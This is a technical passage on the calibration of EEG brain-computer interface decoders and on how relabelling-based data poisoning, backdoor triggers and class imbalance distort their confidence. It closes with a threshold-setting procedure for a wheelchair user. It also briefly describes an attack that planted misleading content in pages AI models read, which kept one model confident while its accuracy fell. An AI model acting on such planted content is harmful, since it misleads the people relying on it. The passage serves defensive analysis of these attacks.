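ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

In the example, the expected calibration error is (20 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.25) / 40 ≈ 0.14, or about 14 percentage points. The net calibration error keeps the sign of each gap, so a negative value means overconfidence. It is only −0.04 in the example because underconfidence in the first row cancels much of the overconfidence in the other two.

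The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the classification is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and the score here is 0.233. With more than two classes, some researchers sum the squared differences over all classes, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

A decoder that is right on 70% of trials and outputs 70% confidence on every trial would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21, but a confidence threshold would accept either all of its commands or none. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that the decoder's confidence is higher when it is right.

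Temperature scaling divides the decoder's scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the confidence and a T below 1 raises it, while the chosen class stays the same. With T = 2, the ECE in the example falls to 0.11 and the Brier score to 0.225. No single temperature can correct the whole table, because the 60% confidence is too low and the 95% confidence is too high.

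### How relabelling biases the probabilities

Relabelling can distort a decoder's probabilities even if the trigger never appears. Suppose there are 50 left-hand and 50 right-hand source trials, and an attacker relabels 20 of the left-hand trials as "right hand". This is a 20% poisoning rate, the same as in the one poisoning test with different label sets. The labels are now 30% "left hand" and 70% "right hand". A trial equally typical of both movements should get a 50% probability of "right hand", but a decoder that learns the new split gives it 70%, all else equal. At a 5% poisoning rate, the split is 45/55 and the decoder gives 55%. These figures and those in the next table are calculated, not measured.

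Class weighting makes each label count equally in training, regardless of how many trials have it. Whether this removes the bias depends on whether the decoder can recognise the relabelled trials. The table shows the probability of "right hand" for trials without a trigger, before and after weighting.

| Poisoning rate | Decoder recognises relabelled trials? | Ambiguous trial (deserves 50%) | Unmistakable left-hand trial (deserves 0%) |
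|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 70% → 50% | 40% → 22% |
| 20% | Yes, by the trigger | 62.5% → 42% | 0% → 0% |
| 5% | No | 55% → 50% | 10% → 8% |
| 5% | Yes, by the trigger | 53% → 48% | 0% → 0% |

In the first row, weighting corrects the ambiguous trial. Without weighting, the decoder gives even an unmistakable left-hand trial a 40% probability of "right hand", because 20 of the 50 left-hand trials have the wrong label. Its confidence in "left hand" then can't exceed 60%, so an 80% threshold would block every left-hand command.

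In the second row, the decoder has learned that the trigger explains the false labels. Without the trigger, there are 30 left-hand and 50 right-hand trials, so the decoder gives an ambiguous trial a 50/80, or 62.5%, probability of being right-hand. Weighting by the label counts of 30 and 70 then overcorrects. Class weighting therefore fully corrects only for the share of labels, and only if the decoder hasn't learned anything else from the false labels.

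The table also assumes that the attacker chooses trials at random. Some of Jiang and colleagues' methods choose the clearest trials to relabel instead, which would probably do the most harm to confidence on the trials that a threshold is meant to let through.

Temperature scaling can't remove this bias either. It can move a probability of 70% closer to 50% but never all the way, and it adjusts both commands in the same way even when the decoder is overconfident about one and underconfident about the other. Adding a constant to one command's score can correct the ambiguous trial, but the builder needs labelled trials from the target user to choose the constant.

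### What a few labelled trials can show

Label alignment (LA) uses the labelled target trials to decide where to move the source trials, so the labelled target trials are a poor test of the decoder's confidence. Suppose there is one labelled trial per class, diag(4, 1) for feet and diag(1, 4) for tongue. The decoder gives each class a probability proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the Riemannian distance to the class mean. Each labelled trial is its own class mean, so its distance is 0 from the right class mean and 1.96 from the other, and the decoder gives the right class a probability of 98%.

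The decoder would classify both labelled trials correctly even if it did badly on new ones. It would give a new foot trial at diag(2, 1) only 87% confidence, and many real trials would lie closer to the boundary or on the wrong side of it. A builder who chose a temperature using the two labelled trials would push it towards zero, because higher confidence always looks better when every answer is right.

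Fresh trials avoid this problem, but ten of them reveal little. If the decoder gets seven of ten right, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy runs from about 40% to 89%. The interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed accuracy, n the number of trials and z is 1.96. With 70 right out of 100, the interval narrows to 60–78%.

Small samples also inflate the ECE, because it counts chance deviations in both directions as errors. A perfectly calibrated decoder that stated 70% on each of ten trials would have an average ECE of 0.11. Spreading the trials over more bins would raise the ECE further.

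### When class proportions change

Confidence can also go wrong without any false labels, if the target user gives one command far more often than the other. Li and Kawanabe explain why with a model of what Riemannian alignment does. After alignment, and apart from a rotation that is the same for everyone, a trial's features are

B(**1**_y − π) + ε.

Here **1**_y is a list with 1 for the trial's class and 0 for the others, π lists that person's class proportions, B holds the typical features of each class, and ε is noise. If everyone has the same proportions, Bπ is the same for everyone and harmless. Otherwise, alignment shifts all of one person's trials relative to everyone else's.

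For example, suppose a single feature averages +1 in "forward" trials and −1 in "stop" trials, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A decoder trained on balanced data assigns 88% probability to the correct class for a typical trial of either kind. If the wheelchair user goes forward five times as often as they stop, the feature's overall average is 0.67. Alignment subtracts this average, which moves the forward average to 0.33 and the stop average to −1.67. The probability assigned to the correct class is now 66% for a typical forward trial and 97% for a typical stop trial, so an 80% threshold would ignore a typical attempt to move. Balanced accuracy falls from 84% to 79%.

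Li and Kawanabe's method, SPDIM, adds one correction matrix per person after alignment and leaves the rest of the decoder unchanged. It chooses the matrix without labels, by making each prediction as certain as possible while keeping the predictions overall spread over the classes so that the decoder doesn't assign everything to one class.

They tested it on imagery datasets, after removing trials to create a 5:1 imbalance in the target data, and on sleep recordings, where some stages are naturally more common than others. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent for the same network, TSMNet.

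| Test | No alignment | Aligned means | SPDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery, new people, balanced | 60.3 | 69.6 | not tested |
| Imagery, new people, 5:1 | 60.0 | 66.4 | 68.5 |
| Imagery, same people on another day, 5:1 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| Sleep stages, 394 patients | 66.3 | 64.9 | 69.9 |
| Sleep stages, 32 healthy people | 68.3 | 70.1 | 73.5 |

For imagery on new people, the imbalance lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and SPDIM recovered 2.1. Alignment was still much better than no alignment. For the sleep patients, aligning the means did more harm than good, and SPDIM was 5 points more accurate. Li and Kawanabe warn that noise and outliers can make SPDIM shift the data in the wrong direction. They don't report calibration errors, and a method that rewards confident predictions could make a decoder overconfident. The gains in accuracy therefore don't establish that the decoder's probabilities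 are reliable.

Euclidean alignment (EA) uses no labels, so relabelling alone can't cause this shift under EA. But an attacker can cause it by deleting trials to hide the relabelling. At a 5% poisoning rate, with five of every 100 trials relabelled from left-hand to right-hand, deleting ten real right-hand trials makes the label counts equal again at 45 each. The recordings then contain 50 real left-hand trials and 40 real right-hand ones. LA should be less exposed because it aligns each class separately, though the false labels would contaminate its class means.

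### How well calibrated EEG decoders are

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI*, Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of covariance-based decoders with neural networks. Using four datasets, they trained each decoder on 80% of one person's trials and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average ECE, and MDM means minimum distance to mean.

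| Dataset | MDM | MDM with temperature scaling | CSP with LDA | One convolutional network | Five networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyrl | 0.163 | 0.155 | 0.231 | 0.214 | 0.276 |
| Zhou | 0.163 | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.202 | 0.264 |
| Competition IV, 2b | 0.186 | 0.066 | 0.074 | 0.121 | 0.209 |
| Competition IV, 2a | 0.156 | 0.146 | 0.136 | 0.164 | 0.198 |

Suurmeijer and colleagues conclude that the probabilities from CSP with LDA and from temperature-scaled MDM are fairly reliable, while the networks are overconfident. This fits dataset 2b well. On the other three datasets, even the best decoder was off by 12 to 16 points, though part of that error comes from small samples. If they used both sessions of dataset 2a, each person had about 115 test trials, and even a perfectly calibrated decoder would have had an ECE of roughly 0.08. They chose the temperature on the training data,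 which they think may explain the slight overconfidence that remained.

None of these decoders was tested on a new person or another day. Kim and Parker Jones (2025), in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, split dataset 2a by session and found much larger calibration errors, with ECEs from 0.22 to 0.41. Their covariance-based decoder was the worst, with an average confidence of 73% but an accuracy of 30%, where guessing gives 25%. Such low accuracy suggests the decoder itself was poor, so the result may exaggerate how much calibration worsens between sessions.

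They also tested confidence thresholds, but the decoders' confidence contained too little information for the thresholds to be useful. They counted a decision as right if the system blocked a wrong classification or allowed a correct one. For EEGNet, the safest threshold blocked 68% of commands and gave the right decision 56.7% of the time. Blocking every command would have scored 54%, because EEGNet was wrong on 54% of trials. For the other three decoders, the thresholds blocked 82% to 87% of commands and scored 62% to 70%, slightly worse than the 70% to 73% from blocking everything.

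Pretrained EEG models can also be badly overconfident. *Matched-Input Estimates Differ in Sign Across Architectures* tested nine people on a later session and found that models with frozen layers needed average temperatures of 3.5 to 9.5, compared with about 1.03 for a convolutional network. Temperature scaling brought the ECE of one pretrained model, CBraMod, down to the range of the ordinary networks. Another, LaBraM, was about as well calibrated as ShallowConvNet, with an ECE of 0.087 compared with 0.081, but it did poorly at the task, with 33% accuracy on four classes compared with 70%.

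Zhou and Liu (2026), in *GRAFT-EEG*, ran a much larger test of a decoder on new people, using 41,342 left-hand and right-hand trials from 253 people in five datasets and holding out one whole dataset at a time. They fixed the decoder and all its settings, including those for calibrating its confidence, before opening the held-out recordings, and used their labels only for scoring. Balanced accuracy was 60.9%.

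A well-calibrated decoder with 61% accuracy must be unsure most of the time, because its average confidence equals its accuracy. If a share s of its trials have at least 80% confidence and the rest have at least 50%, its average confidence is at least 0.5 + 0.3s. That average is 0.609, so s is at most 36%. For the wheelchair user, whose LA decoder was between 56% and 59% accurate with one labelled trial per class, the limit is between 21% and 29%. If half of such a decoder's commands pass an 80% confidence threshold, the decoder is overconfident.

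Some decoders fail more obviously on new people, assigning most trials to a few classes with high confidence. *EEG-Fusion* (2026) calls these decoders "confident but collapsed". Its method runs three decoders, estimates from unlabelled trials how well each is doing, and penalises any that has collapsed. A builder could watch for the same sign without collecting labels, though a user who really does repeat one command would trigger a false alarm.

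### Withholding uncertain commands

Rejecting uncertain trials can make a decoder much more accurate. In *Confidence-Aware Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from EEG* (2025), an average of 32 networks recognised 13 spoken classes with 70.9% accuracy, which rose to 87.0% when only the most confident half of the trials was kept. On dataset 2a, the accuracy of Suurmeijer and colleagues' temperature-scaled MDM rose from under 60% to over 80% when they rejected 70% of trials. Both results are for decoders trained and tested on the same person.

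The benefit shrinks on new people. In *Uncertainty Quantification for cross-subject Motor Imagery classification*, Manivannan, de Jong and colleagues (2024) trained networks on eight people from dataset 2a, then tested them on unused trials from the same eight and on the ninth person. They measured how often a wrong classification had higher uncertainty than a correct one, where chance is 50%. For an ordinary network, this fell from 76% on the same people to 67% on the new person. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar data, including an average of ten networks, did no better. Manivannan and colleagues left out the ECE because they wanted to know whether uncertainty identifies errors, not whether the probabilities match how often the network is right.

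### Attacks on confidence

An attacker can target confidence directly. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes small changes to a model's input that make its calibration much worse without changing its accuracy. Lowering confidence can also disable a system, because a wheelchair that moves only when the decoder's confidence is above a threshold would stop responding.

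Those attacks change inputs during use, not training data. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) describes another such attack, which planted misleading content in pages that AI models read before choosing an action. One model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 36.8%, but its average confidence was still 83.4%. Its calibration error on clean pages was low, so testing on those pages alone would not have revealed the problem. EEG decoding is only loosely comparable, but a decoder that is well calibrated on clean trials may likewise be overconfident on triggered ones.

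No published experiment appears to have measured confidence calibration under LA with poisoned source data, and no known study has poisoned an EEG decoder's training data specifically to distort its confidence. A backdoored decoder is likely to be very confident when the trigger is present, because every training trial with the trigger had the same label. A confidence threshold might then block genuine commands more often than the attacker's.

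Uncertainty might still help to detect a trigger if the builder measures it differently. In *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks*, Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues (2019) recorded how an image network's internal layers responded to clean images, then looked for images that produced unusual responses. This could reveal a triggered input even when the final probability is high. The method needs clean reference data, which for a BCI would have to be the target user's own trials. EEG from a tired user might also look as unusual as a triggered input.

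### Setting a threshold for one user

The following procedure checks confidence after the builder has screened the sources and chosen a decoder.

1. **Divide the target user's labelled trials into three sets.** Use one for alignment and fine-tuning, one for choosing the temperature and threshold, and one only for the final test. The last should come from another day if possible, with commands in realistic proportions.
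2. **Compare accuracy with average confidence separately for each command the decoder outputs.** With few trials, use two or three bins at most. Overconfidence in one command and underconfidence in the other suggests relabelling or a change in class proportions, which a single temperature won't fix.
3. **Repeat the comparison without each source subject.** Look for a person whose removal changes confidence in one command much more than in the other, even if accuracy stays the same.
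4. **Check confidence on triggered trials too.** Reuse the triggered test trials from the screening, and record how often the final decoder and the target-only one output each command above the threshold. This is more informative than the ASR alone, because the device acts only on commands that pass the threshold.
5. **Accept a threshold only if the lower end of the Wilson interval is high enough.** The interval should cover only the commands that pass the threshold in the final test.

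The device's response to an uncertain trial matters as much as the threshold. If it carries on with the previous command, withholding an uncertain "stop" leaves the wheelchair moving. Kim and Parker Jones's system halts and waits instead, which is a better default. The builder can also set a high threshold for "forward" and a low one for "stop", since an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than an unintended move forward.

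The fifth step takes a lot of data. If 90% of the accepted commands are right, the builder needs about 60 accepted commands for the lower end of the interval to reach 80%. A decoder that accepts 30% of trials would need 200 trials to produce that many, which is about 27 minutes of recording. Checking both commands separately would take about twice as long. Reusing other people's recordings was supposed to avoid a calibration session of that length. A builder who can't collect this much data should limit the decoder to uses where a wrong command does no harm, such as a typing program with an undo key.
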